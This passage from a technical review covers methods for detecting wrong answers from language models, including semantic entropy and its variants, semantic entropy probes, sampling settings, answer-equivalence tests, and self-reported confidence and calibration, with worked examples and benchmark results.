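If eight answers give 1932 and two give 1933, with similarities of 1 within a year and 0 between years, the score is 1 − (8×8 + 2×2)/100 = 0.32. If the two minority answers instead give "the early 1930s" and have a similarity of 0.5 to the other eight, the score falls to 0.16, while discrete semantic entropy is 0.50 in both cases. A single answer can also be scored, as *D<sub>i</sub>*/*M*, which equals the answer's frequency when every similarity is 0 or 1.

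A second graph measure, EigV, amounts to a count of groups that need not be a whole number. It uses the eigenvalues *λ<sub>k</sub>* of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that records how closely the points connect:

$$U_\text{EigV}=\sum_k \max(0,\,1-\lambda_k),\qquad L_\text{norm}=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix and *D* has the sums *D<sub>i</sub>* on its diagonal. The score is exactly 2 for the two separate years and 1.22 when the minority answer is "the early 1930s".

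Kernel language entropy, the method that Nikitin and colleagues propose, also starts from a network but ends in an entropy. For each pair of answers, the program adds 1 for every direction in which the entailment model finds entailment and 0.5 for every direction it labels neutral, so the weight *W<sub>ij</sub>* runs from 0 to 2. It then computes

$$K=e^{-tL},\qquad L=D-W$$

and rescales *K* so that its diagonal adds up to one. The exponential lets similarity spread through the network, so two answers with a close neighbour in common also count as related, and *t* sets how far it spreads. The score is the von Neumann entropy, which is the ordinary entropy formula applied to the eigenvalues *μ<sub>k</sub>* of *K*:

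$$\text{KLE}=-\sum_k \mu_k\ln\mu_k$$

For just two answers and *t* = 0.5, the scores work out as follows.

| Relation between the two answers | Weight | Kernel language entropy | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict each other | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neutral in both directions | 1 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| One entails the other, as with the date and the year | 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Entail each other | 2 | 0.37 | 0 |

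Even for two paraphrases, the entropy is above zero at this value of *t*, though a larger *t* would bring it closer to zero. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable kernel reproduces semantic entropy exactly. In this kernel, the entry for a pair of answers is *p*/*m* if both belong to the same group, with size *m* and probability *p*, and zero otherwise. Each group forms a block with a single non-zero eigenvalue, *p*, so the formula above becomes the entropy over groups.

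Another modification drops the entailment model and groups the answers by distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) reports results competitive with entailment-based grouping. However, its program tries only two or more groups unless the embeddings are practically identical, so answers such as "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" may never all end up in one group. The printed formula also adds an answer's probability once for each time the model produces it, so an answer is weighted by both its frequency and its probability. With many samples from the bridge example, the shares would approach 0.90 and 0.10 instead of 0.78 and 0.22, and the entropy would be 0.33. A program that weights by token probability should count each distinct wording once.

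### Predicting the entropy from a single pass

All these scores require several answers for every question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid this by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. The method therefore needs access to the model's internals.

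To build the training set, they generated one answer per question by greedy decoding and stored the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They then sampled ten more answers per question at temperature 1 and computed discrete semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy at the cut-off that kept the scores in each group as close as possible to that group's average. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts a question's group from the hidden state. Training needs no correctness labels, so any set of suitable questions will do.

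The probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They worked almost as well on the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything, which would let a system decline a question without generating an answer. Some of the highest AUROCs overstate how well the method works because they come from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, many of which call for a yes or no. Answers to such questions can't vary much in meaning, so a probe can score well just by recognising this type of question.

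Kossen and colleagues found further evidence that the probes track uncertainty when they gave Llama-2-7B the passages that contain the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had been trained without passages.

Probes can also be trained directly on correctness labels to find wrong answers. These did about as well as entropy probes on question sets that both had trained on. On unseen sets, the entropy probes scored 2 to 11 points higher in AUROC (on a scale of 100), depending on the model. Correctness probes may pick up features of a particular dataset that do not carry over to others. Neither kind of probe did as well as the methods that sample ten extra answers.

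### The original short-answer results

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of models without instruction tuning. With the 30-billion-parameter model and ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, better than predictive entropy, with or without length normalisation, and far better than P(True). Its lead widened as model size increased from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters.

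Much of the signal came from the number of groups alone. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 1.89 distinct meanings on questions it answered correctly and 3.89 on those it got wrong. Using that count as the score gave an AUROC of 0.79, 0.04 below semantic entropy. On CoQA, where the model averaged 1.77 meanings even on questions it got wrong, the count's AUROC was 0.66.

Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to six instruction-tuned models, which gave one-sentence answers to 400 test questions from each of five question sets. They withheld the supporting passages because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for length-normalised entropy over wordings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. Semantic entropy stayed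 between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and they suggest that it might become more competitive for very capable models.

P(True) was competitive in Nikitin and colleagues' experiments, which covered all five of the question sets and some of the models that Farquhar and colleagues used. With Llama 2 70B Chat, P(True) beat semantic entropy on four of the five sets and averaged 0.77, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.79 for kernel language entropy. With Falcon 40B Instruct, the averages were 0.74 for P(True), 0.75 for semantic entropy and 0.79 for kernel language entropy. The two studies' results may differ partly because Nikitin and colleagues used DeBERTa to judge entailment, whereas Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 after finding that it agreed well with human raters.

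### Results on newer models

Semantic entropy's lead does not hold across newer models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and on the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA when the small models answered without reasoning first.

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
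| Sequence probability | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| Number of groups | 0.701 | 0.757 | 0.809 | 0.831 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.650 | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.833 |
| Deg | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

Semantic entropy scores 22 points higher than sequence probability on Llama-3.2-3B but 9 points lower on Qwen3-4B, even though sequence probability takes only a single pass. P(True) is the best method in the table for Qwen3-4B but no better than guessing for Llama-3.2-3B. Ou and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models are better at judging their own answers. A method chosen from one model's results could be a poor choice for another model of similar size.

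Counting the groups does at least as well as semantic entropy in every column, unlike in Kuhn and colleagues' tests. On these models, the benefit seems to come from grouping the answers, while the probabilities and the entropy formula add no visible benefit. Deg and EigV ranked first overall when Ou and colleagues combined seven metrics across the small models. In this table, their AUROCs differ from each other by less than 0.001 and exceed that of a plain count by at most half a point.

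Agreement became more informative when the models reasoned before answering. For Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of the group count rose from 0.701 to 0.846 and that of semantic entropy from 0.699 to 0.806. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the count reached 0.871 with reasoning, but semantic entropy reached only 0.742. Semantic entropy's weighting by token probability may explain this gap. Two 200-token responses with average log-probabilities of −0.20 and −0.25 per token differ in total probability by a factor of about 22,000, so unless the calculation corrects for length, one of ten samples can receive nearly all the weight. Discrete semantic entropy avoids this problem because it counts samples instead of weighting them by probability.

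Semantic entropy also scored modestly in recent tests other than Nguyen and colleagues'. *BEACON* reports 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for its best imitation of SelfCheckGPT, compared with 0.825 for the best run of its own detector, which combines 31 features. That comparison uses the developers' own benchmark and favours their method. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured 0.58 for semantic entropy with five samples per question on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions that models tend to repeat consistently.

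In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions, using recent Llama and Qwen models. They found that how well a detector works depends on both the task and the model, which matches the pattern in the table. They also found that gathering the evidence, for instance by generating the extra answers, often takes more computation than any other step.

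The results for DeepSeek-V3 are the least encouraging for methods based on agreement. On TriviaQA, Deg and EigV reached an AUROC of only 0.573, the group count 0.572 and SelfCheckGPT 0.479. The first three scores are nearly identical, which suggests that those methods could detect little more than whether all the samples agreed. If so, an AUROC of 0.573 means that the samples disagreed only about 15 percentage points more often on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right. The samples would have agreed on most of the other errors. Agreement worked better on GSM8K, where Deg reached 0.685, but on a set of 164 programming problems Deg fell to 0.415, which is worse than guessing.

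## Choosing the number of samples, the temperature and the test of sameness

Every score based on agreement depends on how many answers the program samples, at what temperature, and how it decides that two answers mean the same thing. Published evaluations differ in all of these settings, which may partly explain why their results disagree. More samples, a higher temperature and a stricter test of sameness all tend to raise semantic entropy, so a decision threshold chosen under one set-up will flag a different share of answers under another.

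### The number of samples

A small sample can miss rare meanings. A meaning with probability *p* is absent from *M* samples with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>. If *p* is 10%, ten samples miss the meaning 35% of the time and twenty miss it 12% of the time. Discrete semantic entropy assigns zero probability to a missing meaning. Its score also cannot exceed ln *M*, because *M* answers can form at most *M* groups. This limit is 1.61 for five samples, 2.30 for ten and 3.00 for twenty.

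On average, then, the score falls short of the true entropy. If the model can give *K* different meanings, the shortfall is roughly

$$\frac{K-1}{2M}$$

The table compares this approximation with the exact average for ten samples. The first row is the bridge example.

| Possible meanings | True entropy | Average score from ten samples | Shortfall | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with probabilities 0.78 and 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
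| Five, equally likely | 1.61 | 1.38 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Fifty, equally likely | 3.91 | 2.18 | 1.73 | 2.45 |

The approximation fails when there are more meanings than samples, and in practice nobody knows *K*. The shortfall grows with the number of meanings, so it compresses the upper end of the scale more than it reorders the questions, and is a bigger problem for thresholds than for ranking. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) measured the semantic entropy of programs that GPT-4o wrote for 175 programming problems, grouping equivalent programs. The average rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty, and rose much more slowly after that.

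Some programs divide the entropy by ln *M* to make different sample sizes comparable, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) does. This makes the maximum 1 for every *M*, but the same distribution of answers then gets a lower value as *M* grows. When a model is evenly split between two answers, for example, the true entropy is 0.69, and dividing by ln *M* gives 0.43 for five samples, 0.30 for ten and 0.23 for twenty.

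Ten samples is the usual choice. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough, although semantic entropy's advantage over length-normalised entropy kept growing as they added samples. *Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) used five because earlier work had found similar results with five and ten. But five samples allow only seven different discrete scores, so many more questions get the same score. *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* instead makes each sample more informative by penalising repeated meanings during generation, then corrects for the resulting bias. This method requires control over the decoding.

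### Correcting for meanings that did not turn up

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from a limited catch. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow their solution, which relies on the number of meanings that turn up exactly once, *f*<sub>1</sub>. If there are many of these, there are probably others that the sample missed. With *k* groups among *M* samples, the estimated number of meanings is

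$$\frac{kM}{M-f_1}$$

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The method estimates that there are 50/7, or about 7.1, meanings in total and assumes that the five observed meanings hold 70% of the probability. It multiplies each group's share by 0.7, then divides each entropy term by the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear at least once in ten samples. A meaning with an estimated probability of 0.07 has a 52% chance of appearing, so its term nearly doubles. The corrected entropy is 1.81, compared with 1.36 from the raw counts. McCabe and colleagues' "hybrid" version uses EigV as the number of meanings when EigV is larger than this estimate, or when all the answers differ and the formula would divide by zero.

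They tested the correction on five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from 100 samples as the reference. On BioASQ, the mean squared error of the ten-sample score fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model. Even the lowest uncorrected figure, 1.64, corresponds to a typical error of 1.28, more than half of the scale. On HotpotQA, where the model also receives supporting text, the error started lower and fell from 0.09–0.68 to 0.06–0.45.

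The corrected entropy was also better than other versions of semantic entropy at finding wrong answers, but McCabe and colleagues found plain EigV and kernel language entropy better still. Someone who only needs to rank answers by uncertainty may therefore gain more by switching to one of those scores than by correcting the entropy.

The correction can overshoot. If nine answers agree and one differs, the correction raises the score from 0.33 to 0.53, even if the model gives the differing answer only once in a thousand draws. For three questions with Gemma-3-12B, the corrected score was roughly ten times the reference value for this reason. The correction also does not account for grouping errors. If an entailment model wrongly puts a paraphrase in a group of its own, that paraphrase is counted as a meaning that occurs once, and therefore as evidence of further unseen meanings.

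*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) estimates the missing probability *m* differently. It starts with a trial value for *m*, multiplies the observed shares by 1 − *m*, and spreads *m* over an estimated number of unseen meanings. It then calculates how much probability a sample of the same size would miss, on average, under that distribution. The estimate is the value of *m* that equals the calculated result. For the groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, with two unseen meanings, *m* is 0.20 instead of 0.30. In simulations with ten samples, SENECA had the lowest average error whenever there were more categories than samples. A variant of it came third overall at finding language models' wrong answers. No estimator of entropy is unbiased in general, and McCabe and Huang point out that those with little bias may vary more from sample to sample.

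The Bayesian method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) makes fuller use of token probabilities. It starts from a prior belief about how the model might divide its probability among meanings, updates this belief with the observed counts, and reports the average entropy. It also rules out any division that gives a meaning less probability than its sampled wordings have in total. In the bridge example, a single sample of "In 1932" shows that 1932 has a probability of at least 0.42, so the method can be useful even with one sample. The method also gives a variance, so the program can stop early on easy questions and draw more answers on hard ones. It needed 59% of the samples to match the AUROC of the estimators that Farquhar and colleagues used.

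However, the result depends on the prior, most of all when the answers agree. Suppose all ten answers have the same meaning, the prior is flat, and there are no token probabilities. The estimated entropy is 0.25 if the model could give two meanings and 0.84 if it could give five, while a plain count gives zero in both cases. Ciosek and colleagues learn the likely number of meanings from a small training set, so that set should resemble the questions the system will receive.

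### Temperature

Lowering the temperature also lowers the score. In the bridge example, semantic entropy is 0.35 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.53 at 1 and 0.63 at 2. *Generating with Confidence* (2023), which introduced Deg and EigV, suggests that such methods would not work at very low temperatures, where the samples hardly differ. Raising the temperature adds variety but makes the answers less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues found the best balance on TriviaQA at an intermediate temperature of 0.5, where semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy both had their highest AUROC.

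Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not find their method particularly sensitive to the sampling scheme. They also restricted each draw to the 50 most likely tokens and to the smallest set of tokens that holds at least 90% of the probability. Both restrictions remove unlikely tokens, so they tend to make the samples less varied, as a lower temperature does. Reproducing their sampling therefore requires both restrictions as well as the temperature.

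Cecere and colleagues found more variation in the best temperature. They tried temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 with four models and four question sets, and judged correctness on a separate answer generated at 0.1, so the temperature affected only the uncertainty score. Semantic entropy worked best for Falcon-40B at 0.6 on TriviaQA but at 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, it worked best at 1.0 on TriviaQA.

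They propose drawing each of the five samples at a different temperature, evenly spaced between 0.1 and 1.0. On average, this performed 3.77% worse than the best fixed temperature for each model and question set, which they identified afterwards from the test results. A fixed temperature that had worked best on other models and question sets was 5.34% worse, and a random one was 5.85% worse. At an AUROC of 0.80, mixing temperatures improves on the fixed temperature chosen from other models and question sets by only about 0.01. Mixing is a reasonable default without labelled examples, but the share of samples in each group no longer estimates the model's probabilities at any one temperature. For a calibrated score, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* recommends fitting a single temperature, because it found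 that the usual fixed values led to poor calibration and ranking.

Token entropy can also set an upper limit on temperature without labels. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that token entropy rises smoothly with temperature up to a point and then rises sharply. When the model had to reproduce its greedy output at the same high temperatures, the entropy was much lower, so the jump comes largely from the sampled text deteriorating. The method uses this turning point to choose a temperature for combining several answers, not for scoring uncertainty, but disagreement between answers sampled above it probably reveals little about what the model knows.

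Below that limit, a higher temperature can help separate right answers from wrong ones. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that as temperature rose, token entropy increased much faster in Qwen3-4B's wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems than in its right ones. This difference was not reliable for hard questions, where correct solutions could also have high entropy.

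### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

The test of sameness can greatly change the entropy. Farquhar and colleagues print three sampled answers to a question about BSkyB's launch date. One gives 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. The strict test, which requires entailment in both directions, separates the first answer from the other two, and the entropy is 0.64. A lenient test that accepts entailment in either direction groups all three together, and the entropy is zero. The maximum for three answers is 1.10, so the choice of test changes the score by more than half its range. Which test is better depends on whether the user needs the exact day.

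The lenient test can also make the score depend on the order of the answers, because the program checks a new answer only against each group's first member. Suppose the answers are 1998, 1 October 1998 and 5 March 1998. If 1998 comes first, both dates join its group and the entropy is zero. If 1 October comes first, 5 March starts a new group and the entropy is 0.64.

This shortcut is safe if sameness is transitive, meaning that A must match C whenever A matches B and B matches C. Mutual entailment is transitive in logic, but an entailment model's outputs may not be. The model might give a probability of 0.55 that A and B match, 0.55 that B and C match, and 0.45 that A and C match. With a cut-off of 0.5, all three are grouped together if B comes first, but C is left in its own group if A comes first.

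Recent work, including *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), still uses the shortcut. Some of that paper's experiments also cut each pair of answers to 100 tokens in total, so the entailment model could not detect a difference near the end of two long answers. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) adds a step that re-examines pairs close to the cut-off. Deg, EigV and kernel language entropy avoid the problem because they use all pairs at once.

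The cut-off varies between programs. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* requires an entailment probability above 0.5 in both directions, while other programs take whichever of the three labels is most probable. A pair with probabilities of 0.45 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.20 for contradiction passes only the second test. Embedding methods also need a cut-off. Raveendran and colleagues tuned theirs for each combination of model and question set, which requires correctness labels.

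McCabe and colleagues compared several grouping methods with human judgement on 131 questions that have more than one correct answer, using 100 GPT-4o-mini responses to each question. When the responses had several meanings, an entailment model agreed with the human annotator on 85% of pairs. Embeddings reached 82% at a strict cut-off but only 66% at the loosest one tested. When all the responses meant the same thing, the entailment model's agreement was 89%. Even one mistake matters in that case, because wrongly separating one answer from nine others raises the entropy from zero to 0.33.

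### The same fact in different words

Entailment models and embeddings tend to make opposite mistakes. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested each on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming the French capital. This mistake makes a model that knows the answer look uncertain. General-purpose embeddings gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other but differed only in the key fact, which hides real disagreement between answers.

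Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement on answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the same questions, using another model's labels of which answers were right or wrong. Training makes two correct answers more similar than a correct and an incorrect one by a fixed margin. The model reads each answer once, together with the question, so ten answers take ten passes instead of up to 45 comparisons in each direction. It improved existing scores in 120 of 126 test settings. The best combination had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

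This suggests that how answers are compared matters more than the formula applied afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues found little difference between entailment models, but Hoche and colleagues argue that none of the available options suited the task. Their training would also tend to treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as the same answer, provided that the labelling model marks both as correct. It relies on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for a request such as "Name a piece by Beethoven". It also never uses pairs of wrong answers, so the model learns only indirectly to judge whether two wrong answers mean the same thing.

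### How errors in the comparison limit accuracy

Knowing the comparison's error rate is not always enough to correct the entropy. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that depend on which meanings are compared, since close meanings are easier to confuse.

For example, suppose an entailment model labels two answers "same" 90% of the time if they share a meaning, 40% of the time if one means A and the other B, and 10% of the time otherwise. It will label 65% of pairs "same" if the language model answers A and B equally often, and also if the language model answers A 81% of the time and C 19% of the time. But the true entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 0.49 in the second.

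Telling such cases apart requires patterns of verdicts across three or more answers, and these patterns are noisier than verdicts on pairs. Liu and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of error, two distributions with different entropies can have identical relevant statistics on up to four answers, so the estimate has to use groups of five.

Rare meanings make the problem harder. In the simpler case where every pair of different meanings has the same error rate, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, show that the best achievable accuracy depends on how many meanings can be rare and on

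$$N=M^K\Delta^{2K-2}$$

Here Δ is the chance that two answers are labelled "same" when they share a meaning, minus the chance when they don't. If Δ halves, keeping *N* constant takes about 2.5 times as many samples with three possible meanings, and three times as many with five. These results concern large samples and comparisons far less reliable than DeBERTa's, which Kuhn and colleagues found to be 93–96% accurate, so they don't give an error bar for ten samples. They do show why it is worth measuring errors separately for different kinds of pair.

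### Checking the settings on one's own data

The best settings vary so much that a developer should measure how much changing them affects results on the intended task. Most of these checks can reuse one set of stored answers.

1. Collect about 300 typical questions, generate the answer that a user would see for each, and label it right or wrong. Keep these answers and labels fixed throughout.
2. Sample 40 more answers per question at the planned temperature, and ten each at a lower and a higher one. This takes 18,000 generations. Save the text and any token probabilities.
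3. Divide the 40 answers into four sets of ten and compute the score from each. The spread of the four AUROCs shows how much of any later difference could be due to the draw alone.
4. Compute the score from 5, 10 and 20 of the stored answers, then from the ten at each temperature.
5. Regroup one set of ten with a second entailment model, with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, with the lenient test, and in several random orders. None of this requires new answers.
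6. Label about 200 pairs of answers by hand, including short against long answers, general against specific ones, and pairs near the cut-off. Count wrong merges and wrong splits separately.
7. For every change, record the AUROC and the share of questions that move across the planned threshold. A setting can leave the AUROC unchanged and still double the number of flagged answers.

With 300 questions, of which the model answers half correctly, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, so small differences are weak evidence that one setting is better. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) compares the accuracy of reasoning whose entropy falls at every step with that of other reasoning. On 300 questions, the gap was 23.1 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. Each gap has a standard error of about six points,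 so the differences between them are too small to show which temperature is best. When a developer's own results are this close, the setting that needs the least compute is a sensible choice, as long as the threshold is fitted with that setting.

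## Asking the model how confident it is

Asking the model about its own answer takes less compute than sampling ten answers, since the simplest versions need at most one extra call. It can also, in principle, detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, because the model may still give the repeated answer a low confidence rating.

The resulting score is either P(True) or verbalised confidence, which is a number or phrase that the model writes as text.

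### Prompts and their cost

The table shows prompts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) and *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), adapted to the bridge example.

| Method | Sample prompt | Extra calls | Token probabilities needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | "Question: When did the bridge open? Proposed answer: 1932. Is this (A) true or (B) false?" | One, for a single token | Yes |
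| P(True) with alternatives | The same, after "Some other ideas: 1932, 1933, 1932, 1931, 1932" | One, plus four more sampled answers | Yes |
| Percentage with the answer | "When did the bridge open? Give your answer and the chance, from 0 to 100%, that it is right." | None | No |
| Percentage in a second turn | After the answer: "How likely is that to be right, from 0 to 100%?" | One | No |
| Several guesses | "Give your four best guesses and the chance that each is right." | None, but a longer reply | No |
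| Confidence words | "Give your answer, then pick one: almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely, almost no chance." | None | No |

For P(True), the program reads the probabilities of the two labels and rescales them:

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}$$

If "A" has a probability of 0.63 and "B" 0.27, P(True) is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70. Without token probabilities, the program can ask the model the true-or-false question many times and count the replies, as Tian and colleagues did, but each score then takes many calls. The version with alternatives lists five sampled answers, including the one to judge. The list shows how often that answer recurs, so this version combines self-report with agreement among samples.

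Asking for a percentage in the same turn as the answer takes the least computation, but the request can change the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that studies comparing prompts usually have this problem, so they mix changes in confidence with changes in the answer. Asking in a second turn keeps the answer fixed. Asking for several guesses makes the model divide its confidence among competing answers, and the program keeps the guess with the highest figure.

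When a model states its confidence in words, the words have to be converted into numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes the conversion in its prompt, which lists ten phrases from "No chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Tian and colleagues tried two other conversions, one based on a survey of 123 people and one based on how often the model was right when it used each phrase.

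### The early results

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on Anthropic's base models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking of answers. Showing the model alternative answers helped considerably on short answers but less on programs and written solutions to mathematics problems. The largest model's answers were correct far more often when P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall.

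Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a number. They used addition and subtraction problems, and set the target confidence for each to the model's accuracy on that type of problem. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the answer's token probability (lower is better). On multiplication and division, the token probability did better, scoring 0.104 compared with 0.155 for the stated confidence. Giving the same confidence for every multiplication and division question would have scored 0.153.

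Tian and colleagues showed that models tuned on human feedback could state useful confidence figures without being trained to do so. The commercial models did not return token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share that gave the most common one. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 for these estimates and 0.024 for stated confidence. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, stated confidence lowered the ECE only from 0.219 to 0.201, but asking for four guesses lowered it to 0.056. Many later papers cite this work as evidence that stated confidence beats token probabilities, but for the commercial models it compared stated confidence with answer frequency.

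The advantage was also mostly in calibration. Tian and colleagues measured how well each confidence measure ranked answers, using the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 scored 0.937 with stated confidence and 0.950 with answer frequency, and Llama 2 70B Chat scored 0.793 and 0.865. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses on SciQ sharply cut the calibration error but lowered this area from 0.843 to 0.815.

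Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found much weaker results on eight sets of questions that included arithmetic, law and ethics. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.627, and GPT-3 had 0.520 and 0.513. Better prompts reduced ECE but hardly improved AUROC. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it answered 93.6% of the problems correctly and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was only 0.064, but the identical scores could not distinguish correct answers from errors.

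### How much the prompt matters

No prompt was best in all of Xiong and colleagues' tests. GPT-3.5 did best when it gave several guesses. GPT-4 gained most consistently from judging its answer in a separate chat session, where it could not see that the answer was its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests the effect of apparent authorship directly by presenting the same answer as either the model's or the user's.

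The choice of scale also affects how useful the reported confidence is. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses on the usual scale of 0 to 100, so a scale with 101 points may offer only three or four usable thresholds. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better across six models, although models still gave round numbers disproportionately often, even on scales with irregular limits.

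If the provider returns token probabilities, a program can get finer figures by reading the probability of each possible percentage, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* does. A model that assigns probability 0.6 to "95%", 0.3 to "90%" and 0.1 to "60%" would normally write "95%", but the average weighted by these probabilities is 90%.

Changing the type of response can have a far larger effect. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares asking a model for a percentage, for one of five phrases, and for a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass earned nothing. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, so it should answer only if *p* exceeds two thirds. The percentage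 correlated at 0.13 with the phrase and −0.07 with the choice. The model gave a percentage of 90 or higher 13,121 times out of 15,000, but passed on 27% of those questions.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports far more stability. Its robustness score for stated confidence averaged 0.913 when the wording of the confidence prompt changed, with lower scores for models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. The two results may be compatible, because rewording a request is a smaller change than replacing a percentage with a choice. Also, if nearly all the stated figures lie between 90 and 100, a new prompt can change them only slightly, even if it completely changes their order.

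Small changes in reported confidence still matter near a threshold. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept the answers to 99 TriviaQA questions fixed and used equivalent prompts to ask two models how confident they were in them, including one that asked for the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from one. Reported confidence moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. That is a large change for a system meant to flag the worst tenth of its answers, so a developer who rewrites the confidence prompt has to fit the threshold again.

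### Calibration in newer models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using an analysis plan registered in advance. Across all the question sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. Most models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test but underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

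Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model predicts the age at death. It then states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability, so the comparison does not depend on right-or-wrong labels. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

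Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect when they see it in people. It can arise whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it doesn't necessarily mean that models share any human motive for overconfidence. Because of this effect, a correction fitted on easy questions will leave the model overconfident on hard ones.

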